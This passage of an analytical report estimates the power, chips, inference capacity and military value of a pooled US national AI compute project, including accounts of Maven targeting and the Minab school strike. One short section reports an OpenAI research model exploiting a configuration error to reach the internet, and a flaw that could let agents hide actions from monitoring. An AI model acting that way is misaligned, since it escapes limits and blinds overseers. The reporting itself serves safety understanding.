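Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 gigawatts. They start from the 10,200 watts used by a server with eight H100s and add 10 per cent for cooling and other overheads, which gives about 38 gigawatts for 27 million chips. They also expect hardware to become 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, which cuts the total to about 18 gigawatts.

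The last step of the power estimate is doubtful. Its inputs include a utilisation of 0.4, and 18 gigawatts multiplied by 0.4 is about 7.4. But a chip waiting for data still draws much of its full power, and a site's average draw is 60 to 80 per cent of its maximum, not 40. The project would therefore use 11 to 15 gigawatts on average and would have to secure about 18 for the peaks. The Abilene site also suggests a higher figure. At its 1,240 H100 equivalents per megawatt, 27 million would need almost 22 gigawatts before cooling.

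This weakens the conclusion that electricity would not hold the project back. Berg and Ho noted that companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, enough for a 7.4-gigawatt cluster but less than half of what an 18-gigawatt one needs. They also suggested expanding the Abilene site, or one at Homer City in Pennsylvania, with power requisitioned from nearby plants. That would take about 2 per cent of Texas's generating capacity or 6 per cent of Pennsylvania's. For 18 gigawatts the shares rise to about 10 and 29 per cent, and Berg and Ho's claim that residents would "barely feel the impact" is hard to believe. The cost of the generators would rise from their estimate of $8 billion to about $20 billion, still a small part of one year's budget.

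### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster

In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* (2024), Aschenbrenner forecast even larger clusters without assuming a national project. He extrapolated the growth of the largest training clusters, about tenfold every two years, and assumed one kilowatt for each H100 equivalent. The table compares his forecasts with the pooled project and the largest site of November 2026. The site's cost is calculated from Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt.

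| Cluster | H100 equivalents | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest site, November 2026 | 1.5 million | 1.2 GW | about $47 billion |
| Aschenbrenner, about 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | tens of billions |
| Pooled national project, end of 2027 | 27 million | 7.4 GW, or about 18 GW without the 40 per cent factor | about $730 billion |
| Aschenbrenner, about 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | hundreds of billions |
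| Aschenbrenner, about 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | over $1 trillion |

His forecast for 2026 was good. His 2028 forecast looks too early, at least for a single site, since the largest campus that Epoch AI expects in spring 2028 would have about 2.3 gigawatts. His investment forecast was too low. He expected the world to invest about $500 billion in AI in 2026, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues put that year's spending on data centers at almost $1 trillion.

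Aschenbrenner argued that even 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of American electricity production, was within reach. That would take about 1,200 new gas wells, which 40 drilling rigs could complete in less than a year, and about $100 billion of power plants. He thought rules and climate commitments were the only real barriers, though he conceded that building enough turbines would be the harder part. He also thought a cluster of $100 billion or less would probably be enough for artificial general intelligence, in which case a government wouldn't need the largest project on the list.

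### Chips and trial runs

A national project that spends more may not get more chips. Berg and Ho assume that prices keep falling while the project buys, but concede that so much demand could raise them. According to Aschenbrenner, AI chips took up less than a tenth of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, so there was room to expand. The shortages were in memory and in the packaging that joins it to the chips.

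A war over Taiwan might persuade a government to start such a project, but it could cut off the supply of chips at the same time, as Berg and Ho acknowledge. In that case, the project would have only the chips already in the country, so almost all of its gain would come from pooling them.

More money can't eliminate the time that trial runs take. Small tests can mislead, so developers scale up runs in steps and need the result of one step before they plan the next. OpenAI needed more time and people than it expected for GPT-4.5, which reportedly used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. The pooled run would be 500 times the size of Grok 3's.

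It is also unclear what the developers would train on. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run a quarter of this size (5e28 FLOP) that would train a 72-trillion-parameter model on 2,000 trillion tokens of text. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth on a little over 30 trillion tokens. Epoch AI expects that developers would instead spend much of the compute on synthetic data and practice tasks, so the project would need people who could produce these at a scale nobody has tried.

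To finish by the end of 2027, a 100-day run would also have to start by 22 September, with its chips installed and its trial runs finished. The formula counts three full years of spending, so some of the chips bought with that money would arrive too late for the run.

### Time to power

American data centers take an average of 24 months from approval to running their first chips, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The average is 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These figures leave out early planning and the year or so that a 100-megawatt site needs to reach full capacity.

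Good projects go much faster. OpenAI's partners switched on the first 147 megawatts at Abilene in 13 months, and xAI built its first Colossus cluster in a little over four months.

Companies already have strong reasons to hurry. A one-year delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt site $543 million, about 5.5 per cent of the site's value over its life, and a three-month delay costs $178 million. Most of the loss comes from computing time the owner can't sell. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe their model as tentative, because companies keep much of the relevant data private, but the order of the costs is clear. A national project would therefore gain little by urging companies on or subsidising their electricity. It would have to remove obstacles that companies can't remove themselves.

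Most of those obstacles are in the power grid. Large transformers ordered in North America take more than two years to arrive, and sometimes five. Grid operators need more than 55 months to process a request to connect 200 megawatts or more, according to Epoch AI. Many companies generate their own power from gas while they wait, which can save a year or more. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues think this will be difficult at the largest sites, and the turbine maker GE Vernova has sold out through 2028. The Defense Production Act lets the US government put its own orders first, as the Manhattan Project did with its priority rating. A national project would then get its turbines sooner, but other buyers would wait longer because the factories wouldn't produce any more.

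Direct control of utilities might also help less than expected. Officials in the Emirates can order state-owned power companies to put AI sites first, but the average there is only two months faster than in the United States.

A Chinese project would have the opposite problem, because it could build the sites quickly but then have too few chips to fill them. China generates almost two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, and its officials can override local objections. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it probably made only 1 to 4 per cent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025.

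### Local opposition

*The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) describes how quickly federal and state policy diverged. In April 2026, President Trump issued two Defense Production Act determinations that treated the grid and large energy projects as essential to national defence. Less than three months later, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York halted new hyperscale data centers for a year. She argued that residents should not pay for power lines built for customers who might never arrive.

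There is some evidence for her worry in PJM, the grid region that serves 67 million people from the Midwest to the mid-Atlantic. PJM secures generating capacity up to three years ahead, so residents can start paying for a data center before anyone has built it. The region's independent market monitor attributed $6.5 billion of one auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers, including $6.2 billion for future data centers. The calculation largely holds the supply of power fixed, so it doesn't prove that data centers alone raised the price. Sofi also points out that federal regulators oversee the wholesale market while states oversee most retail bills, and no institution can settle who pays in both.

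The Defense Production Act doesn't remove this conflict, and a military emergency could make it worse. The PJM grid region contains about half of American aluminium capacity and 55 per cent of titanium capacity. Companies plan 48.5 gigawatts of data centers there, equal to around 30 per cent of the region's peak demand in the summer of 2025. In a war, an AI project in the region would compete for electricity with munitions factories.

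### Spreading a run over several sites

Developers can divide a training run among distant sites using data parallelism. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and uses its own share of a batch of text to calculate how the parameters should change. The sites then exchange and combine these changes and update their copies before the next batch. The method works well if the exchange takes little time compared with the calculation.

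Epoch AI analysed a 10-gigawatt training run split across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. About 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre would link the sites. Each batch would take about five seconds to process, and exchanging the results between sites would take about 220 milliseconds over links with thirty times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. In the worst case, these exchanges would add five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with $150 billion for the server racks.

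Companies already train models across multiple sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, though nobody outside the companies knows how far apart the buildings were. Newer methods let the copies of a model at different sites exchange changes up to 500 times less often. Start-ups have used these methods to train models of about 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents, but so far those models score worse than others of the same size.

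Spreading a run therefore removes the need to find all the power in one place, which matters because even the strongest American transmission corridors carry only 6 or 7 gigawatts over long distances. The total demand for power stays the same. At the average size in the example, an 18-gigawatt project would need about 40 sites, and the government would have to win permits and local consent for each site and for the fibre between them. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single sites and to spread their runs only when they can't get the power otherwise. For a government, another advantage of spreading is that dozens of smaller sites would be harder to sabotage than one enormous one.

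### The forecast in late 2026

Private companies have already spent far more than the project's budget. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the planned 2026 spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion, about three times the project's Apollo-sized annual budget of $244 billion. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus sites in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, so one company could exceed the project's annual budget. These totals include some non-AI spending. Even so, at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, the $670 billion that American technology companies are putting into compute clusters this year would pay for about 17.6 gigawatts, roughly what 27 million chips would need.

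Most of that capacity isn't running yet, and money is no longer the main reason. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, even though its finance chief said "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). A government with another $244 billion would have to wait in the same queues.

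Public money might matter more if private spending fell. Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027 (LaC News24, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, 2026). But in the bank's November survey, 52 per cent of fund managers thought at least one of those companies would announce a spending cut within six months (PYMNTS, *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, 2026). A government could keep building through such a downturn, when chips and turbines would be easier to get.

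A project that started now would probably fall short of the forecast 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027, though not by much. If the combined compute of the five largest sites doubled every seven months, as the record for a single site has, they could begin a run of about 9e28 FLOP in late September. That is a little under half of the forecast, and smaller sites could supply part of the rest. The project would still need companies to hand over their chips within months and the trial runs to go well the first time.

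Berg and Ho also did not account for pauses in training, and both leading American developers paused some of theirs in 2026. Anthropic said in August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. In September a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company suspended training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

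OpenAI spent the pause testing its own defences with teams of AI agents, which found previously unknown flaws. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, separately found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

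Eleven days is more than a tenth of a 100-day run. When OpenAI stopped, its competitors could carry on. If a pooled project had to stop for the same reason, most of the country's best chips would stand idle until engineers fixed the problem. Its managers would face heavy pressure to restart early, especially if they believed a rival government was close behind.

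## How many copies of a model could it run?

When a training run ends, its chips can run many instances of the finished model at once, each handling one stream of work, such as a conversation or a coding job. A developer trains a model once and then needs only chips to run more instances, whereas a ministry has to train each new analyst. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on LessWrong, quotes Dario Amodei's claim that the resources used for training could run millions of instances. Many of the military and economic arguments for a national cluster depend on how many instances it could run.

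### The ideal figure

Suppose a developer uses 1e27 FLOP, a little less than the outside estimate for Mythos 5, in a 100-day run. The cluster has to sustain about 1.2e20 FLOP per second. With 8-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation, that takes about 146,000 H100 equivalents, a tenth of Colossus 2.

To produce a token, the chips do about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter they use. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and researchers call those the active parameters. A model with 500 billion of them needs about 1e12 FLOP per token:

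**1.2e20 FLOP per second ÷ 1e12 FLOP per token ≈ 1.2e8 tokens per second**

At 20 tokens per second each, that is enough for about 6 million instances. Twenty tokens is roughly 15 English words. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* treats 500 words per second as 50 times human thinking speed, so on that scale each instance would think about 1.5 times as fast as a person.

### Memory, long inputs and idle time

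The ideal figure leaves out the text a model has to read and the time chips spend waiting for memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the output of real hardware for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with 1 trillion parameters, about 32 billion of them active.

The chips first process the whole input at once and store intermediate results in memory. The speed of this stage depends mainly on arithmetic. They then write the answer one token at a time, and at each step they have to fetch the model's parameters from memory, 500 gigabytes in this case. That takes a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips almost a millisecond, however little arithmetic follows. Operators therefore process hundreds of requests together, so that one fetch serves all of them. With inputs of 8,000 tokens, a rack's total output rises until it handles about 870 requests at once, when arithmetic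 becomes the limit. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, the limit comes at about 130 requests.

Epoch AI calibrated this model on 111 measured runs of an earlier Kimi version. The chips achieved 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their memory speed, which lowered the estimate for a rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

The example cluster would have about 800 such racks. The model it runs needs about 16 times as much arithmetic per token as Kimi, so the table shows Kimi's output divided by 16. The per-rack figures for longer inputs come from Epoch AI's estimates for all the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025.

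| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Kimi K2.6, tokens per second per rack | Example model, tokens per second on the whole cluster | Instances at 20 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ideal) | – | 120 million | 6 million |
| 8,000 | 400,000 | 20 million | 1 million |
| 25,000 | 125,000 | 6 million | 300,000 |
| 128,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 | 25,000 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps. An agent mostly rereads its own history, and the chips can store the results of processing that text instead of computing them again. Such cached text makes up more than 85 per cent of agents' tokens, according to figures from the model marketplace OpenRouter reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Dividing by 16 is also too pessimistic for long inputs, because the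 work of looking back over them grows more slowly than the number of parameters. A long-running agent therefore probably falls between the last two rows.

Stored text still takes up memory, even while the agent waits for a test to finish or a person to reply. At Kimi's rate of about 35 kilobytes per token, a history of 262,000 tokens needs about 9 gigabytes. Demand also varies during the day. If the chips are busy 70 per cent of the time, the example cluster would run roughly 20,000 to 200,000 instances, 30 to 300 times fewer than the ideal figure.

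Even this range may be too high. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article on Epoch AI's new index of inference performance, reports that the measured output of Nvidia's GB300 on the newer Kimi K3 was about half of what the index predicted. The range could also be too low, because nobody outside the companies knows how many active parameters the leading models have. If the model were the size of Kimi, the same cluster could run about 16 times as many instances.

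The type of chip matters more for running models than for training them. Epoch AI's index gives a GB300 eight times the capacity of Nvidia's older H200 for running agents, though its advantage in 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running agents grew almost twice as fast as its 8-bit computing power, which rose 2.6 times. Two countries with the same number of H100 equivalents could therefore run very different numbers of copies.

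On the same assumptions, Colossus 2 could run 200,000 to 2 million instances, and the five largest sites together could run about 700,000 to 7 million. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) use the supply of memory, rather than arithmetic capacity, to estimate that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the most capable models. Amodei's "millions" is plausible for a whole country's chips but too high for the cluster that trained the model, at least while agents work with long inputs.

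The number of copies a cluster can run changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists an estimate that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Better chips and catch-up progress both contribute. A cluster that can run 100,000 copies of today's best model might run a million copies of an equally good model a year later on the same hardware.

### What one instance can do

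The usual way to compare an instance with a person is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model's horizon was about an hour. Extrapolating from the average rate of progress, using Ho and colleagues' conversion between capability scores and task length, would put the best model's horizon at about 30 hours by late 2026, with a range of 15 to 65. Few tests contain enough tasks of that length to check this estimate.

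A horizon of 30 hours means that a model succeeds in half of its attempts at tasks that take human testers about 30 hours. The model itself may finish in much less time. Someone who needs five such successes in a row would get them only 3 per cent of the time. METR's tasks come mostly from software work, where a program can check the answer, and its human testers start without the knowledge that an employee builds up over months.

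The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measures hacking tasks by how long they take a person. Its figures are more relevant to military use, but a test network is easier to break into than a real one whose defenders respond.

In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. None of them met the standard it sets for an employee. The test covered only one small organisation's work, but it is a reason not to count each instance as a worker.

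Running many instances can make up for a model's unreliability when answers are easy to check. If ten instances each have an independent 50 per cent chance of solving a problem, at least one will succeed 99.9 per cent of the time, and a program can pick out the correct answer. This works for finding a bug or proving a theorem. It helps much less with a budget or a war plan, because someone has to read all ten versions and may not recognise the best one. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their chances aren't fully independent.

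How well the copies can work together also limits what they achieve. Epoch AI's economist Phil Trammell argues that even millions of virtual researchers may make limited progress if nobody can divide a problem among them, coordinate them and combine the results.

A reasoning model also delivers fewer tokens to the user than it generates, because some are hidden reasoning. If nine out of ten tokens were hidden, an instance generating 20 tokens per second would deliver two. The International Energy Agency estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that reasoning and agentic tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text tasks.

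The best way to convert instances into workers would be to count the tokens needed for a day of useful work, but there is no good measurement of that yet. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a benchmark of low millions to low tens of millions of tokens per human workday. One instance writes about 1.7 million tokens in 24 hours. If the benchmark counts only written tokens, 200,000 instances would do about 170,000 workdays of labour a day at 2 million tokens per workday, but only 17,000 at 20 million. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million written tokens per employee per day. At that rate, one instance could write as many tokens as almost two Meta employees use.

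### How companies divide their compute

Public evidence on how companies divide compute between training and inference is limited, partly because they disclose little and partly because analysts count different things. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, collects most of the available figures. OpenAI expected to spend $2 billion on inference in 2024. Epoch AI puts the company's compute spending on training and research at $5 billion, so inference would be less than a third of the total.

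Older figures from companies with large consumer services, by contrast, show inference using more than training. Google reported in 2022 that inference used 60 per cent of its machine-learning energy. Facebook gave 70 per cent of its AI power capacity to inference, 20 per cent to training and 10 per cent to experiments, though this split may date from before it began to train very large language models.

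EPRI and Epoch AI concluded in August 2025 that the future split of computing power between training and inference was unclear. Reasoning models increase demand for inference, but higher demand gives developers a reason to train better models. They cite a theoretical argument that the two should stay roughly equal. A better model gets more out of each token, and a developer that runs more tokens gains more from a better model, so neglecting either one wastes money spent on the other. They also expect several companies to do very large training runs at the same time, which would keep training's share high. If training runs stopped growing, inference would use most of the computing power.

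Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports in a footnote that the IEA found in April 2026 that AI energy use had "shifted decisively from training to inference", mainly because reasoning and agents need more computation for each task. The same footnote cites McKinsey, which projects a later shift, with inference overtaking training from 2027.

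The sources disagree partly because they count different chips. The IEA covers AI's energy use worldwide, while EPRI's most recent figures describe one leading developer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If they spent two-thirds of their compute on training and experiments, that work would have used about a sixth of the world total. Training and experiments at Google, Meta and Chinese developers would add to that share, but inference could easily be the larger use worldwide even if the leading developers spent most of their compute on developing better models.

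The two reports were also published eight months apart, and the evidence since then favours the IEA's view of the trend. By August 2026, agents were using 14 times as many tokens on OpenRouter as in February, and people were using 2.8 times as many. OpenRouter is only one platform, and computing load grew less than token use because cached tokens need far less computation than new ones.

### Choosing in a crisis

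Chips that are running a model can't also train the next one. If a government took half of a developer's training compute for inference, Cunningham and colleagues' slope implies that the next model would score about 4.5 points lower on the ECI, which is almost four months of progress at the recent rate. The actual setback would be larger, because the developer would also have to run fewer experiments.

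In a crisis that lasted a few weeks, a government would probably choose inference. Stopping a training run for a month delays the next model by about a month, whereas copies that help with operations are useful immediately. A contest that lasted several years would favour research, since a rival that kept training would eventually have the better model. But a government can't know at the start how long a crisis will last.

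There would also be little spare capacity. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. Firms that had reorganised their work around AI would lose part of their daily output if a government took their share of computing capacity, so the government would have to weigh military operations against the economy and research.

Some measures could soften this choice:

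- **Use scattered chips for inference.** Inference doesn't need a large, closely networked cluster, as EPRI points out, so a government could move it to smaller sites and keep the biggest for training. This works only if the smaller sites have free chips.
- **Give most users smaller models.** Epoch AI expects a shortage to push everyday users towards cheaper models anyway. Moving civilian users to a Kimi-sized model would free about 94 per cent of the chips they had used for the example model.
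- **Run fewer but faster copies.** The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis finds that more agents on one system raise its total output but slow each agent down. An urgent job may need the opposite, at the cost of fewer tokens overall.

The boundary between research and inference is also becoming less clear, because developers increasingly use running copies of their models to do research. AI 2027 forecasts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies, each at 50 times human speed, on 6 per cent of its compute. That depends on large efficiency gains and specialised chips, and nothing measured so far comes close. If it did happen, a government could meet most of its operational needs with a small share of the chips, and the hard part would be deciding what the copies should work on.

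## What would it add to military and intelligence work?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies could use a national-scale cluster to train a better general model, tune that model on their own classified records, or run many copies of it on reports, images and plans. How much each use helps depends on the mission, and none can help until the agencies get the model onto their own networks.

### How a commercial model reaches classified networks

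Armed forces keep their most sensitive data on networks with no connection to the internet, so the chips at a commercial site such as Colossus 2 can't serve those networks directly. The developer or a cloud company has to copy the trained model's parameters onto chips in a secure data center. Security officials then have to approve the installation, and engineers have to connect the model to the software that staff already use.

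One such piece of software in the US military is the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and planning platform that Palantir developed with the Pentagon. It combines more than 150 data inputs, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Oman Observer's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* reports that Maven ran first on Anthropic's Claude and later on Grok. The Pentagon's version of Grok, the Grok Gov Model, is derived from xAI's commercial models. In June 2026, a Pentagon official said it was one of four models able to support national security work and one of three equipped for highly classified settings, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*.

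New models can be slow to reach military and intelligence staff. Microsoft opened a GPT-4 service for American intelligence agencies on a top-secret cloud in May 2024, about 14 months after OpenAI released the model. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a 14-month delay leaves staff with a model about 16 points behind the latest. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set a target of 30 days from a model's public release, which would cut the gap to about one point. If the Pentagon meets that target, its staff will gain about as much from faster approval as they would from a tenfold increase in training compute.

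The strategy also called for contracts that let the Pentagon use a model for any lawful purpose. *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused to allow Claude in fully automated strikes or domestic mass surveillance, and that the partnership ended. A dispute like this can suddenly remove one of the few approved models, however many chips the country has.

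Agencies need more than approval to make use of a model. Jim Mitre works at RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government. In a video published with his March 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, he said that the government needs enough compute on the right networks and operators who can experiment with the models (Mitre, 2025). At this stage, an agency can also tune a model on classified data to teach it the agency's abbreviations, equipment and report formats, but there is little public evidence of how much this helps.

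### Reading and fusing intelligence

The cluster would mainly let intelligence agencies analyse more data. Satellites, intercepted signals and aircraft probably already give the United States more data than its analysts can read, according to Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. A model can read all of it and pick out the small part that an analyst needs to see.

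Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, said Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network, according to C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026). Stanley compared this to 1.5 billion words, or up to 6 million pages.

Two billion tokens a day is a lot of reading but takes little computing. It is about 23,000 tokens a second, or what roughly 1,200 instances would write if they never stopped. Even if every token were newly written, which overstates the load, the example model in the previous section would need between one and about 40 of its cluster's 800 racks of chips, depending on the length of its inputs. Meta's staff used about a thousand times as many tokens a day. Stanley's figure covers only one system on one network, so the whole military uses more.

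Fields (2026) reports in *Musk's Grok chatbot used to launch thousands of missiles at Iran* that Stanley listed report writing, logistics forecasts, planning and analysis of enemy positions among Grok's uses. Public accounts of his statement show how much text the system handles, but they include no accuracy figures, so they don't show how often an analyst could rely on the result.

Combining several sources into one picture is harder than summarising each of them. Burdette and six RAND colleagues examine this problem in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026). According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, the team describes fusing information as "NP-hard", meaning that no known method solves every case quickly as the problem grows.

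When several sensors detect the same vehicles, a program has to work out which detections belong to the same vehicle. Real programs discard implausible matches and usually find a good answer quickly, but trying every match can be impractical even for Colossus 2. If three sensors each detect the same 20 vehicles, there are about 6e36 ways to match the detections. Colossus 2 would need about 64 million years to try them all, even if it could check one with every operation, and one more vehicle would multiply the number of matches by 441.

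Missing information would limit what a larger cluster could add to intelligence work. No model can analyse a vehicle that no sensor has detected, and an opponent can use AI to make detection less likely. RAND researchers describe "fog of war machines", software that would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. A larger cluster would therefore help with hiding forces as well as finding them.

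### Targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel began a joint air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, with the US part named Operation Epic Fury. Stanley later stated under oath that Maven's AI workflows had let US forces use over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 different targets in 96 hours. That is about one target every three minutes. He credited the Grok Gov Model with the gain in efficiency.

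The Justice Department filed his statement on 15 June to support xAI in a lawsuit brought by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The NAACP says that 27 gas turbines powering xAI's Colossus data centers lack the required permits. Stanley therefore had a reason to stress how much the military depends on Grok. He didn't explain how operators used Grok, according to C4ISRNET, and he didn't identify any of the 2,000 targets, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Official Admits Musk AI Tool Grok Was Used*.

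It is also unclear how much of the work Grok did. The Washington Post reported in March that the Pentagon had used Claude with Maven while planning the attacks, as Gungor notes. Both accounts could be true if Maven offered more than one model at the time.

There is better evidence that the software saved staff time. In earlier conflicts, drawing up a proposed target list could take staff hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* cites Bloomberg interviews in which people familiar with a Pentagon review said Maven helped cut much of that work to minutes. Nobody has published an estimate of how many targets the US would have hit without AI. The total also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were within range, and no model could increase that number in four days.

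Stanley called the ability to field data centers at massive scale "as foundational to our modern defense posture as traditional munitions production". He argued that losing the turbines would limit xAI's ability to train future versions of Grok. That concern about later models is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the campaign needed a gigawatt site. SpaceXAI also shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and Cursor, which means much of the site's output is unrelated to Grok.

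### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not published its internal inquiry, so most of what is known comes from Bloomberg's interviews with more than two dozen current and former US officials.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images showed walls separating the school from the compound by about 2017, and a football field a year later. An American analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.

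The New York Times had earlier found that targeting officials used images that were about seven years old and didn't show the school. This seems to conflict with the commercial images from 2017 and 2018, and the public accounts don't explain the difference.

Other safeguards also failed. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the order for an overwhelming assault left less time to check each one. The Pentagon had cut the teams that look for civilians near targets, and none of their members reviewed the site. Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir said it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

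The reports don't establish that an AI system chose the school by itself. Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, says people make the final decision on what to strike. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States committed a war crime in the strike.

More compute would not have corrected the database. A better model would have used the same outdated entry unless someone had also given it access to the analyst's 2019 note. Checking for such conflicts would have taken little compute, however. If a program needed 100,000 tokens to reread the file on each target, checking the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken 100 million tokens, about 5 per cent of the daily volume on the top-secret network. Palantir added a tool of this kind to Maven after the strike, and it has already found some anomalies, according to Zee News. But the pace of the campaign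 left little time to act on warnings.

### Cyber operations

In cyber operations, a better model can matter more than many extra copies, because breaking into a network takes a long chain of steps and one failure can end the attempt. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network that takes 32 steps to break into fully. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts.

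If every step had the same independent chance of success, a 30 per cent success rate overall would mean about a 96 per cent chance at each step. Raising that to 99 per cent would let the model finish about 72 per cent of its attempts. A modest improvement in the model can therefore take it from succeeding occasionally to succeeding most of the time. The 30 per cent figure comes from only ten attempts, though, so the true rate could lie anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent.

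An attacker with spare chips can make up for an unreliable model by trying many times, but on a real network a failed attempt can alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

OpenAI later rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cyber risk, the top level of the company's own scale. That level is meant for models that could find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems without human help. The rating is a reason for caution about releasing the model, but it doesn't measure what an intelligence agency could do with the model against a particular opponent.

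Attacks on another state's military networks have other limits that chips do little to remove. The attacker usually has to keep its access for a long time, which gives the defender more chances to notice. It also can't test its software on the real target without risking discovery, as Winter-Levy points out. A cluster could help engineers build a virtual copy of the target, but the copy would be only as accurate as their knowledge of a secret network.

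Defenders can use the same models. Today an attacker needs to find only one flaw in the millions of lines of code a defender has to protect. Burdette's team thinks AI could reduce this advantage by helping programmers write software with fewer flaws. A country with early access to the best model could check its own systems before anyone else had a comparable tool. But an AI system that monitors a network also becomes a target, because an opponent who takes it over gets access to everything it monitors.

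### Weapons design and simulation

In weapons design, the cluster could run physical simulations as well as AI models that do the work of engineers. AI chips are not ideal for simulations because many physics programs need 64-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about 60 times more slowly than the 8-bit numbers used in AI models. Engineers can sometimes train an AI model to approximate a simulation, and the model suits the chips better, but they need data from accurate simulations or physical tests to train it.

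The larger claims are about engineering labour. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI-assisted research could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s, without any progress in robotics. He uses the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much of the cost is office work:

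| Category | Share of spending | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | Mostly engineers, plus test sites, propellant and hardware |
| Sales and administration | 21–22% | Finance, legal work, contracts, compliance |
| Cost of revenues | 31–51% | Technicians, factory engineers, materials and parts |

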